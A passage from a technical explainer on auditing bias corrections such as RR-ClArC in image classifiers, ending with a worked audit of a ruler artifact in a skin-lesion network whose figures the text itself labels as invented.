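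Because opposite effects can cancel in the average, the pass mark should also limit the share of changed diagnoses. This takes more data. Even if no diagnosis changes, it takes about 150 pairs to show with 95% confidence that the share is below 2%. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests edits to language-model prompts against harmless rewordings. In its simulations, comparing the output distribution for each example detected moderate effects that counts of flipped answers mostly missed. The logit should therefore be the main measurement, with the count of changed diagnoses as a check.

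The pass mark also has to be larger than the smallest effect the test can detect. Mohammad and Younis put that minimum at about 0.04 for the hull's share of sensitivity, so their test could not enforce a limit of 0.01.

### Measuring something that training did not target

After RR-ClArC, a small response along the CAV is weak evidence that the correction worked, because RR-ClArC trains that response to be small. Other corrections raise the same problem. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers against an adversary, a second classifier that tries to recover the writer's demographic group from the representation. By the end of training the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier fitted to the same representations did substantially better. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias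 Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same result for networks that predict age.

With ordinary training, Deng and colleagues' penalty reduced the squared distance between the average activations for men and women from 0.090 to 0.001. But a new probe still identified gender 80.0% of the time, and the new biased head improved only from 40.0% to 44.6%. The distance also depends on scale, so halving every activation and doubling the head's weights would divide it by four without changing any prediction.

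For RR-ClArC, Pahde and colleagues used an independent measurement in an early version of their study: the share of the prediction heatmap that fell on the timestamp in skin photographs. For a VGG-16, that share was 62% before correction, 55% after correction with a filter-CAV from a support vector machine, and 26% after correction with a pattern-CAV. An engineer who checked only the response along the filter-CAV could have missed that most of the heatmap was still on the timestamp.

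Every audit should include at least one measurement that the correction did not optimise. For a claim about whether the network still uses the artifact, that measurement should be the image-level effect.

### A complete audit with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital has corrected a VGG-16 skin classifier with RR-ClArC, using a pattern-CAV for rulers at the last convolutional layer. An engineer takes 400 test photographs without rulers and makes two copies of each, one with a pasted ruler and one with a blank card of the same size. The image-level effect is the logit with the ruler minus the logit with the card. The control is a network with the same starting weights, trained on data where rulers are equally common in both classes.

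The engineer writes down the pass marks first:

- **Frozen use:** the 95% interval for the average image-level effect lies within ±0.165, and the upper 95% bound on the share of changed diagnoses is below 2%.
- **Further training:** the network passes the test for frozen use, and it needs at least 80% as many training steps as the control to reach half of the original ruler effect.
- **Recovery:** the upper 95% bound on the AUC is below 0.55 for every probe in each class.

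| Measurement | Before | After | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe AUC, last convolutional layer | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Linear probe AUC, last hidden layer | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Nonlinear probe AUC, last hidden layer | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Directional effect: derivative along the CAV × length of a ruler's displacement | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Image-level effect on the logit, with 95% interval | 3.60 (3.48 to 3.72) | 0.06 (0.05 to 0.07) | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) |
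| Diagnoses that the ruler changes | 268 of 400 | 3 of 400 | 1 of 400 |
| Steps to reach half of the original effect on biased data | 0 (already there) | 40 | 300 |

The frozen classifier passes. Its image-level effect is significantly different from zero, so the ruler still has some effect, but the whole interval is well inside ±0.165. Three of the 400 diagnoses changed, which gives an upper bound of 1.9% on the rate of changed diagnoses. The directional effect is consistent with this result, though it adds little after RR-ClArC. The result applies to rulers like the ones the engineer pasted, so a hospital that buys rulers of another colour should run the pairs again.

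The claim that the representation can safely be trained further fails, because the corrected network recovers half of the ruler effect in 40 steps, 13% of the 300 the control needs. Probes would not have revealed this, because the AUC at the frozen convolutional layer could not change and the AUC at the last hidden layer is within 0.02 of the control's. The hospital can deploy the classifier provided that nobody retrains it without a new audit. If the hospital needs a network it can update, the engineer could train all the layers on harmless lesions with pasted rulers and repeat the relearning test. This kind of correction held up in Min and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

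The claim that no one can recover the ruler from the activations fails, with AUCs of up to 0.97 against a limit of 0.55. The control also fails, although it never learned to use rulers, so better debiasing of the classifier is unlikely to help. If the hospital has to keep rulers out of the activations it shares, it should crop them out of the photographs before running the network.
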